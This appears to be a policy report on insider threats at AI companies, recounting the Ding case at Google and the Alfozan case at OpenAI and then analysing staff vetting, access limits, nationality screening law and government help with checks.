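Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs for the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models. The designs covered the chips, the network hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

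NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded these designs to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. According to the March 2024 indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which made the transfers harder to spot.

The known number of files grew as the investigation went on. The Justice Department's first announcement, reprinted in Silicon Valley Daily's *Google Engineer Charged With Sending AI Secrets to China* (2024), mentions more than 500. Its announcement of a second indictment in 2025, in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, gives more than 1,000. Spread evenly over the period, 1,000 files would be about three a day, while the experienced engineer in the previous section's example could take almost 30 extra documents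 a day without setting off an alarm.

By around June 2022, weeks after the first upload, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about his dealings with either company. They also said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his badge so that he would appear to be at the office.

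Google began investigating Ding before it discovered the main theft. According to the 2024 indictment, the company noticed in early December 2023 that he had uploaded more files, this time from China to a second personal account. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Later that month he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer, bought a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned.

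On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google already had these records, but it did not recognise their significance until outside news gave it a reason to search, nineteen months after the first upload.

After an 11-day trial, the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August 2026. He ruled that the evidence did not prove Ding had the Chinese government in mind between May 2022 and April 2023, when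 he was copying the files. Some of the most suggestive evidence dates from after that period. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme towards the end of 2023, and in November of that year he circulated a document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

Some later press reports blur this distinction. The Wall Street Journal's article in Mint says Ding gave the material to China, and the Reuters story in NDTV says he was convicted of stealing on China's behalf. The surviving trade-secret convictions establish neither claim. The ruling also does not resolve what his two companies did with the files.

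On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

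### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Alfozan as an engineer in July 2025, paying him $385,000 a year and granting him $2.2 million in shares (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). He had studied at MIT and Berkeley, worked at Meta for five years and been a founding engineer at a delivery start-up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*.

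The recorder was in an executive conference room where OpenAI's leaders held meetings and briefed government officials. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter it. It is unclear how he got in.

He did have an employee's access to information about the building, and the questions he put to a productivity tool left investigators a record. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the allegation that he asked it about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times, identifies the tool as Codex. It adds that he repeatedly asked about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign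 wealth fund.

The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, of a type that sells for $24. OpenAI called it sophisticated, which describes the alleged modifications better than the hardware. Prosecutors say Alfozan encrypted the memory card and prevented the device from exchanging data with the television that powered it. They also say he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to do this.

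Prosecutors believe Alfozan installed the recorder on 28 September 2026. OpenAI staff found it two days later, wrapped in toilet paper behind the television, during what Antena 3 describes as a routine check. The room had no camera, but cameras nearby had filmed him on several dates. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it showed him looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his identity card and a similar recorder.

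Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh with his wife and baby son on one-way tickets. OpenAI fired him that day. It said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

OpenAI's statement does not cover conversations. OpenAI recovered no files from the memory card of the device it found, but prosecutors said in a filing on 23 November that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of OpenAI meetings from throughout September (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). He had allegedly sorted them by date and subject, kept AI transcripts of some and uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what appeared to be the confidential terms of a partnership with another company.

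Antena 3 reports a total of more than 160 hours, recorded over three weeks. Three working weeks contain only about 120 office hours, so either more than one recorder was running or some of the audio was not of meetings in that room.

### Alfozan's defence and the court's rulings

Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer who had no worse intentions. They say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government, booked the flight long before his arrest and gave investigators access to his phone. He was about to start two months of parental leave, which is an ordinary reason for a family to travel.

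Curiosity would explain why an engineer built a recorder, but it explains less well why he would sort and transcribe dozens of other people's meetings, as prosecutors allege. He could still have had a private reason, such as wanting to know where the company was heading, and the charge does not require proof that anyone else received the recordings.

Prosecutors have stressed his contacts in Saudi Arabia. Throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged messages with a member of the royal family, who urged him to join a new Saudi AI venture. He allegedly agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested. In September he hosted a round table that the Saudi communications minister attended. The day after his arrest, his wife and son left the country on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought. He therefore had a route for passing on secrets, but none of the published evidence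 shows that he used it.

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced that Alfozan was charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that he was indicted on 27 October only for interception, not for espionage or trade-secret theft. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

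On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would flee (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November a prosecutor told Tse that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Both statements can be true, since an employee can have such material without having stolen it, but the second leaves further charges possible.

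Tse nevertheless ordered his release that day. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan paid half of the $1 million bond, and three friends guaranteed the rest. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* lists the other conditions, including an ankle monitor and a curfew.

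The next day, prosecutors asked the court to put him back in custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a judge was to hear the request on 3 December. Chhabria, who presided over Ding's trial, will also preside over this one. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that it is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

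### What a check before hiring could have shown

For each fact, the date matters more than how alarming it looks now.

| Fact | Did it exist at hiring? | Could a check have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads | No, they began about three years later | No |
| Ding's roles at Rongshu and Zhisuan | No, they began in 2022 and 2023 | No |
| Alfozan's criminal record | He had none | It would have come back clean |
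| Alfozan's role at a Riyadh venture firm | Probably, but the start date is unclear | Yes, with a web search |
| Alfozan's messages with a Saudi royal | Possibly, since they date from 2025 and 2026 | Only if he disclosed them |
| Alfozan's alleged recordings | No, the known ones date from September 2026 | No |

Even a security-clearance investigation of Ding in 2019 would have found none of the conduct for which he was later convicted. A review in 2023 might have found it if someone had searched Chinese company records or asked why he was travelling. That would have been a check on a current employee, and Google had more than 100,000 employees.

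Alfozan would have looked like a strong candidate. He had been a permanent resident since September 2020, and former employers could confirm his career. His one visible foreign tie was his listing as a venture partner at RAED Ventures in Riyadh, which he joined at around the same time as a Saudi prince, according to announcements on the firm's website. Venture partners typically find or advise start-ups part-time, and engineers with good contacts often take such roles. In an Arabic podcast, he also spoke of wanting to return to Saudi Arabia one day, a common wish among people who work abroad.

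Ties like these are common in the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, according to the Wall Street Journal's article in Mint. Many of them will have relatives, former classmates or business partners who work for a government or a state-backed company. OpenAI was meeting Saudi officials, so an engineer who knew some of them could have seemed useful.

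Such a tie is weak evidence that someone is hostile, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that at the previous section's invented company, which has 8,000 employees and four hostile insiders, 10 percent of all staff have a visible tie to a foreign company or official, including three of the four insiders. The tie is seven and a half times as common among the insiders as among staff overall, but only 3 of the 800 people who have one are hostile, or about 0.4 percent. A company that refused to hire anyone with such a tie would still hire the fourth insider, and would turn away about 266 honest people for each insider it stopped.

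The tie would have justified asking Alfozan what he did for RAED, whether the firm had links to the Saudi state and whether he would report new contacts with officials. OpenAI may have asked these questions, but nobody has published how it vetted him. His answers could have guided decisions about which projects he worked on, but they would not have kept him out of a conference room he already had no permission to enter.

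### Why one case took months and the other took days

| | Ding | Alfozan (alleged) |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the job before the misconduct | About three years | About 14 months |
| Permission | Could open the files for his work | Had no authority to enter the room |
| First misconduct to discovery | 19 months | Two days for the device found, up to a month for the recordings |
| What led to discovery | News of his Chinese company | A routine check of the room |
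| Discovery to arrest | About two months | Nine days |

OpenAI found a physical object where it did not belong, and whoever searched the room did not need to suspect anyone or know what an engineer's normal work looked like. Google had the much harder task of recognising that an employee with permission to read certain files was reading them for the wrong reason.

The gap between 19 months and two days also makes OpenAI look better than it should. If the recordings were made throughout September, someone had been taping meetings for weeks before anyone noticed. If security staff search a room once a week, they have only about a one in seven chance of finding a recorder left there for a day. OpenAI has not published how often it searches its rooms.

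Google detected the December 2023 upload within a week, so its monitoring was not always slow. Ding was in China at the time and may not have disguised those files as he had the earlier ones, or Google may have improved its monitoring since 2022.

The companies also differed in how soon they confronted their suspect. Google questioned Ding within days, accepted his explanation and left his access in place. He then had time to download the stolen files and book a flight. OpenAI left Alfozan at work while it installed a camera and brought in the FBI. The delay produced stronger evidence, and agents arrested him before he could leave, but a suspected eavesdropper remained in the building for several days. Google might have avoided both problems by searching its older records before it spoke to Ding.

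### The Twitter spying case

The best-known earlier case of this kind at a technology company involved two Twitter employees. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed media partnerships in the Middle East. Prosecutors proved that he took bribes from a Saudi official, starting in December 2014 with a luxury watch he later valued at $42,000, according to Townhall's *A Former Twitter Employee Has Been Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022). He then looked up private information about Saudi Arabia's critics. The official also paid two sums of $100,000 into a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father, the second after Abouammo had left Twitter in 2015. A court sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison.

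His colleague Ali Alzabarah allegedly accessed data on more than 6,000 accounts. RTV Slovenija's *ZDA nekdanja zaposlena pri Twitterju obtožujejo vohunjenja za Savdsko Arabijo* reports that Twitter discovered this in late 2015 and confronted him, and that he promptly left the United States with his family. By the time prosecutors announced charges in 2019, he was believed to be in Saudi Arabia, out of their reach. His escape supports OpenAI's decision to gather evidence before confronting Alfozan.

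The Twitter case resembles Ding's more than Alfozan's. Both Twitter employees used accounts the company had given them, and Abouammo's bribes began while he was already working there. Abouammo was also an American citizen, so a company that worried only about foreign staff would have missed him. When the charges became public, Twitter said it limited sensitive account information to a small group of "trained and vetted employees" (FOX59's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019)). Vetting Abouammo before anyone had offered him a bribe would have done little to stop him from taking one later.

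The Twitter prosecutors could trace money from a named official to Abouammo and match it with the accounts he opened. No comparable evidence of payment has emerged in Alfozan's case, which is an important difference. Alfozan's known contacts with Saudi officials were partly public.

### Whether rushed vetting played a part

No source shows that rushed vetting contributed to either case. Nahum, the security executive, only asked whether insider-risk controls were keeping pace with hiring, and Reuters' five sources complained about broad access, not hurried background checks. No published account from either prosecution describes how the employer vetted the defendant.

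Ding's case gives almost no support to the idea that hasty hiring was to blame, because he had worked at Google for about three years before he began to steal. Haste is a more plausible explanation in Alfozan's case. He joined at the end of a year in which OpenAI had roughly tripled its staff, and a busy company might have skipped a question about Riyadh. But he had been there for more than a year when he allegedly hid the recorder, so he was no longer a newcomer, and nearly everything known about his past would have counted in his favour. To blame haste, one would need to know which checks OpenAI skipped and what they would have found.

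The public record also reflects which cases prosecutors choose to bring. Ding's prosecution was part of a federal strike force's work against the theft of advanced technology for foreign powers. Allegations that an employee took files to an American competitor, as in the xAI and Apple disputes, usually lead to a civil suit instead. Criminal cases may therefore overstate how often insiders have foreign ties. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, according to Antena 3, so his case cannot show how often Saudi staff pose a risk.

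The cases also cannot show which company has the bigger problem. If insider prosecutions occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for a company with one case runs from 0.03 to 5.6 expected cases over the same period. The upper bound is about 200 times the lower, and this range does not account for insiders who have not been caught.

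## Deciding who gets deeper vetting

A 40-hour review of each employee at a company of 8,000 would take about 178 person-years. Few companies would pay for that, so a company that wants deeper vetting has to decide who gets it. It could choose people by what they can access or by their nationality, and it could ask the government to help with the checks.

### Security levels and access

The most detailed guidance on access comes from RAND's report on protecting model weights (2024). It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop, and each level adds to the measures of the levels below it. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats.

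| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures on staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new staff |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Regular compulsory training, fake phishing emails, monitoring software on devices |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme, a way to report risks, a warning to staff that the company monitors their use of the weights |
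| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | An advanced insider-threat programme, occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors and others with influence |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material, supervision of everyone near the weights |

An integrity test could be, for example, a staged offer of money for information.

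Level 2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. A company could meet every level 2 requirement and still have no plan for an engineer like Linwei Ding, who had permission to open the files he stole from Google.

RAND's level 3 relies heavily on limiting how many people can access the weights. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, through a connection that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. Permissions expire, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code.

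The limit on output reduces the harm from a vetting mistake. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. A dishonest researcher who used the whole quota to steal a one-terabyte model would need about 83 years. Part of a model may be enough for a thief, so RAND advises companies to plan as if the file were at most a tenth of its real size. Stealing a tenth would still take one person more than eight years, though 50 researchers working together could do it in two months.

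Some experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The experts disagreed most about levels 4 and 5, especially about measures that would slow research or harm a company's culture. The caps are an informed judgement, and nobody has tested whether limiting access to 50 people is much safer than limiting it to 80.

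The Security Level 5 Task Force has since written a standard for the highest level. It proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Khawam and Schnabel.

The Frontier Model Forum also concentrates on access. Its brief recommends that companies avoid permanent login credentials and divide critical tasks between teams so that no single person or team can affect the whole system. Its list of measures against insiders includes no checks before hiring. The Forum drew partly on what its member companies had published, so this may only mean that they had published little about hiring.

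In their safety frameworks, the companies promise stronger protection as their models become more dangerous. RAND found in 2024 that these frameworks did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. Outsiders could test a promise about staff only if a framework named the jobs that require a deeper check and specified whether anyone may start work before that check is complete.

### Who belongs on the list

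Suppose 5 percent of the 8,000 staff can reach the most sensitive assets. Spending 40 hours vetting each of these 400 people would take 16,000 hours, or about 9 person-years at 1,800 hours a year. A large AI company could easily pay for that.

If the company also kept to RAND's caps, at most 170 people would have those kinds of access to the weights, and their reviews would take less than 4 person-years. That would leave 230 places for people who know the most valuable training methods, administrators who can change other people's permissions, and the investigators who monitor staff.

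The saving depends on tight permissions. If 3,000 engineers can read a repository that contains important training code, all 3,000 belong on the list, and their reviews would take 67 person-years. Moving that code to a repository that 100 people can read would probably take much less work.

A list based on computer permissions misses people who can learn secrets in other ways. Executive assistants know who is meeting whom, and cleaners enter rooms where the whiteboards are covered in writing. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of hiding a recorder in a room at OpenAI that he allegedly had no authority to enter. Companies also need locks and room searches, because no list of sensitive jobs will include everyone who might get into a room.

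Managers also have a reason to keep their teams off the list, since reviews delay when new staff can start work. The security team should therefore decide which jobs belong on it. Engineers change teams often, so the company could review people when they request sensitive access rather than when they are hired. An employee of five years who asked for access to the model weights would then go through the same review as a new hire who asked for it.

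### The dispute over foreign staff

The case of Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, was one of those behind new calls to look more closely at foreign staff. Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI, warned in November 2026 that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, according to Mint. Its chair, Amy Kremer, said a spy can learn a lot from a company's projects and partners without stealing a whole model. She is right, but an American employee could pass on the same information.

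In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and other technology companies had tightened their screening of staff and recruits because of concern about Chinese espionage.

US officials considered going further by barring foreign employees at American companies from accessing frontier models, but industry objections kept the ban out of an executive order in June 2026, according to a report in The Information that Khawam and Schnabel cite.

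On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it briefly suspended access worldwide and stopped its own foreign employees from using the models.

Khawam and Schnabel write that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on 1 July but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. It adds that the government never published the order in the Federal Register, where agencies announce their rules.

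The best argument for considering nationality is that a government can put pressure on its citizens abroad. It can threaten their relatives at home, refuse to renew their passports or offer them careers if they return. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Even an honest researcher may have little defence against such pressure, and a company would be foolish to ignore the risk.

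But citizenship is a poor guide to who faces such pressure. A naturalised American may have parents in Beijing, and a Chinese citizen's whole family may have moved to California. A reviewer can learn more by asking about relatives, property and debts abroad. Ahmad Abouammo, the Twitter employee who took Saudi bribes, was an American citizen.

Choosing by nationality would also take more work than choosing by access. Suppose 40 percent of the 8,000 staff are foreign nationals (an invented figure). Reviewing all 3,200 for 40 hours each would take 71 person-years, eight times as much as reviewing the 400 people with the most sensitive access. If 40 percent of those 400 were also foreign nationals, choosing by nationality would still leave the other 240 without deeper review.

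AI companies would also struggle to do without foreign researchers. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, in July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. They also cite MacroPolo's finding that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Both figures describe the field as a whole rather than any one company's staff, and the 70 percent includes people who have since become citizens.

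If an American company turns a researcher away, its rivals can hire them. China recruits scientists, including some with no previous ties to the country, through programmes such as Qiming. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America’s S&T Ecosystem* argues that excluding researchers over their affiliations makes it more likely that a hostile country will gain their skills. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the United States could squander its lead by pushing out Chinese AI talent.

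The best-known precedent is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The US government revoked his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, and in 1955 he left for China, where he led missile development. An AI researcher can likewise take knowledge abroad, though one case does not show how often this happens.

### What the law allows

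Two federal laws limit a company's freedom to choose staff by nationality. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with at least four staff from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and permanent residents, except residents who have waited too long to apply for citizenship. People on temporary work visas do not have this protection.

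Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. It protects visa holders too, and covers working conditions as well as hiring. A company would almost certainly break this law if it rejected every applicant born in China, and would risk a lawsuit if it gave long interviews only to its Chinese-born staff.

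Both laws have exceptions for official requirements. An employer may insist on a citizen if another law or a government contract requires one. It may also refuse someone who fails to meet a national security requirement for the job, but only if the government set that requirement, not if the company created it out of its own fear of spies.

In August 2026, OpenAI settled Justice Department allegations that it had discriminated against American workers by favouring temporary visa holders. The allegations did not concern espionage or vetting. Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case* reports that they involved fewer than ten positions at OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig.

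The dispute was about a step in sponsoring foreign employees for green cards, which grant permanent residence. A company usually has to advertise the employee's job first and show that it could not find a qualified American. The Justice Department said OpenAI left these jobs off its public website, advertised them on late-night radio and required applications by post, all of which would discourage applicants.

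OpenAI agreed to pay $1.2 million in penalties and set aside $2 million for workers the department considers eligible. It also has to post such jobs on its careers site, accept electronic applications, train staff and report to the department. OpenAI said it disagreed with the findings and had settled to move forward with its sponsorship programme.

The cost was more than $350,000 per position. An AI company could therefore face discrimination claims from permanent residents and others if it avoided foreign applicants in response to an insider case, or from citizens if it favoured visa holders.

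Export-control law, by contrast, does distinguish people by nationality. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The company may therefore need a licence before a foreign employee can see the technology.

Under export-control rules, "foreign person" does not include permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. Alfozan had been a permanent resident for almost five years when OpenAI hired him, so an export-control check would have put him in the same category as an American.

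### Khawam and Schnabel's proposal

Khawam and Schnabel want AI companies to keep hiring foreign researchers and to manage the risk with technology control plans. These are written procedures that state who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used them for decades. In these plans, the Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam previously worked on export controls, among other subjects, as a lawyer at the State Department, according to his Just Security profile.

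At an ordinary company, controlled information sits in files, and a log shows who opened them. An AI company's internal model may produce controlled information on request, such as details about a weapon, and it may have fewer restrictions than the public version. One proposal is that the company should therefore log what employees ask the model and what it answers.

Under one proposal, the depth of vetting would depend on the harm a person's access could cause. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of official lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, would also get a review of their contacts abroad. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a more rigorous investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks.

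The review of contacts follows a rule in arms export regulations and checks for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. For the most sensitive jobs, companies could adapt the government's security clearance guidelines, which also cover foreign influence and money troubles.

*Risk Determination and Mitigation NSPM 33*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, similarly grades research projects by risk. A current tie to a harmful foreign organisation, proprietary research or undisclosed information suggests high risk. A past tie or applied research suggests medium risk, and fundamental research without such ties suggests low risk.

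Some employees would still need a licence. Each application covers one person, and the company has to keep that person away from the controlled work while officials decide. Exceptions let companies share some technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the arms rules, the government's policy is to refuse them licences. Khawam and Schnabel would keep these employees out of work designed to produce weapons-related answers, such as some safety tests, but let them use frontier models for other work.

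The proposal would be fairer than a ban and probably more effective, because a person's contacts and conduct are better evidence of risk than birthplace. But the review of contacts could become a nationality test in practice. Nearly every Chinese researcher in California calls relatives in China and flies home to see them. A reviewer who treats each call as a warning sign will flag almost all of these researchers, and a company may quietly stop hiring them because they take so long to clear.

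The proposal also covers only part of the problem. It is meant to deal with foreign employees' access to controlled technology, so it does not require a company to investigate an American who can copy the weights. It also does not necessarily protect a valuable training method, which may be a trade secret without falling under export control. A company could fix both weaknesses by using the same access levels for all staff and adding its own secrets to the list of things to protect.

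Asking everyone with the most sensitive access the same questions would also give the company a better defence against a discrimination claim. If it gave 400 people a 40-hour review, another 2,000 an eight-hour review and the remaining 5,600 a one-hour review, the work would take about 21 person-years, compared with 178 if all 8,000 got the 40-hour review.

California law gives applicants the right to a copy of their background report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate its counter-intelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override such procedural rules for a narrow group of sensitive AI jobs.

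But the right also lets applicants correct mistakes, such as an investigator mistaking a former classmate for a business partner. A company could withhold its sources and still tell the applicant which facts worry it.

### Help from the government

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach RAND's highest security level and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. That level requires a company to protect its weights as strictly as the government protects its most closely held Top Secret information.

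Security clearances would be the most thorough way to vet AI staff, but they take months and require a contract for classified work. Normally only US citizens can hold a clearance, so many of the researchers who build the models would not qualify.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, offers a less formal option. It told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies", which may include help with personnel vetting. The 120-day deadline passed on 3 October. The memorandum does not specify which employees officials would check, what records they would use or what they would tell the company.

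Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. Companies would then benefit from intelligence that no commercial screening firm can buy, such as a report that an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. The employee would have to agree in most cases, because federal privacy law restricts what agencies can disclose about citizens and permanent residents without their consent.

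An honest employee would have no way to answer a secret recommendation against them. When the government moves to deny a contractor's employee a clearance, it normally gives written reasons and a chance to respond. If an official merely advised an AI company against giving someone access, the company would probably comply, and the employee might never learn why they lost a promised job.

The government's checks on academics show why it matters to decide who gets deeper vetting. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports that a federal watchdog found the Pentagon had two people overseeing more than 27,000 research awards. If each worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing else, they would have eight minutes for each award. The researchers' disclosures of foreign funding and affiliations went unchecked.

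The Pentagon plans to use automated vetting and continuous monitoring. University representatives said that earlier AI-assisted assessments contained false conclusions about American researchers' work with China. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that investigates people for security clearances, called such tools "extremely useful" for large data sets but said human analysts must judge context and intent.

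Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme from the first Trump administration. According to Military Times, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists under the programme, then dropped nearly all the charges. AI companies that asked the government for help with vetting could bring the same errors into their hiring, and they would have less reason than a court to demand evidence.

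Companies may also hesitate to give the government influence over who works for them. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, but can waive this requirement for up to a year. One of these policies is that no company may be able to disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the contract requirement as one to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology.

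A company that had argued with the Pentagon about its models might then worry that officials would delay checks on its staff, or advise against a researcher who had criticised the government. There is no evidence that this has happened. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) points out that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, so it is unclear even which models the framework covers. Published rules and an independent appeal would make official vetting harder to abuse.

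Federal law already requires checks on some private employees who never see classified information. Anyone who works with certain dangerous pathogens, even in a private laboratory, must first pass an FBI check against a fixed list of disqualifying facts. Nuclear power plants must investigate staff before letting them enter protected areas alone, and must repeat parts of the investigation later. A similar FBI check could give AI companies access to better criminal records without letting officials decide whom the companies hire, though it would not reveal an applicant's intentions.

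*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, uses the same two industries as models. Under the proposal, government agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. The safeguards could include vetting requirements for staff, and the examiners could check whether companies had met them.

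Official proposals since September have mostly concerned what AI systems do, not who builds them. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that month. According to the Associated Press (AP), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could examine vetting as one of the internal controls, but the AP's summary does not mention staff checks.

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to recommend how the government should oversee AI. In an interview eight days after Alfozan's arrest, the force's head, Jay Clayton, said a central priority was how companies report incidents and how government and industry respond, according to MeriTalk. MeriTalk's report mentions no plans for vetting staff, but the force could still take up the subject before its recommendations are due, around 1 February 2027.

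Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill in September that would have required companies to install a kill switch for rogue AI systems, Mint reports. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the government must treat the companies' security as its own responsibility, not a private business decision. The case is strongest where a theft would endanger the public, because a company has little reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits others. It is weaker for sales plans or product designs, whose theft would mostly hurt the company.

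### Repeat checks and slower hiring

The results of a first review go out of date. If a company reviews people every *T* years and an employee's circumstances change at a random moment, the next review will come an average of *T*/2 years later. That is two and a half years if reviews happen every five years, and six months if they happen every year.

Frequent reviews are practical for a small group. Reviewing 400 people every five years, at 40 hours each, would take about 1.8 person-years annually. Reviewing them every year, at ten hours each, would take about 2.2. The shorter review would be less thorough, but the reviewer could ask every year about new business interests, debts, travel and approaches from strangers.

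The questions help only if people answer honestly or the reviewer can check their answers. An employee is more likely to admit to a debt if the company offers help than if it dismisses people for owing money. The company could also search business registers for outside companies that employees have not disclosed. The legal rules on background reports apply to current staff as well as applicants.

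A busy company can easily postpone repeat checks because no new employee is waiting on them to start. The US Border Patrol's parent agency let more than 15,000 repeat checks become overdue during its hiring surge. A company could avoid this by assigning separate reviewers to repeat checks and suspending the most sensitive permissions of anyone whose check is overdue, which would give managers a reason to complain about the delay.

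A company could also hire more slowly for its most sensitive teams while the rest of the business grew quickly. The table shows a group of 400 people that loses 10 percent of its original members in a year. In the first column, the group grows at the rate OpenAI reportedly planned for the whole company.

| | Growth of 78% | Growth of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| New members | 352 | 120 |
| Newcomer share at the end | 49% | 25% |
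| Longer-serving colleagues per newcomer | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Person-years for 40-hour reviews | 7.8 | 2.7 |

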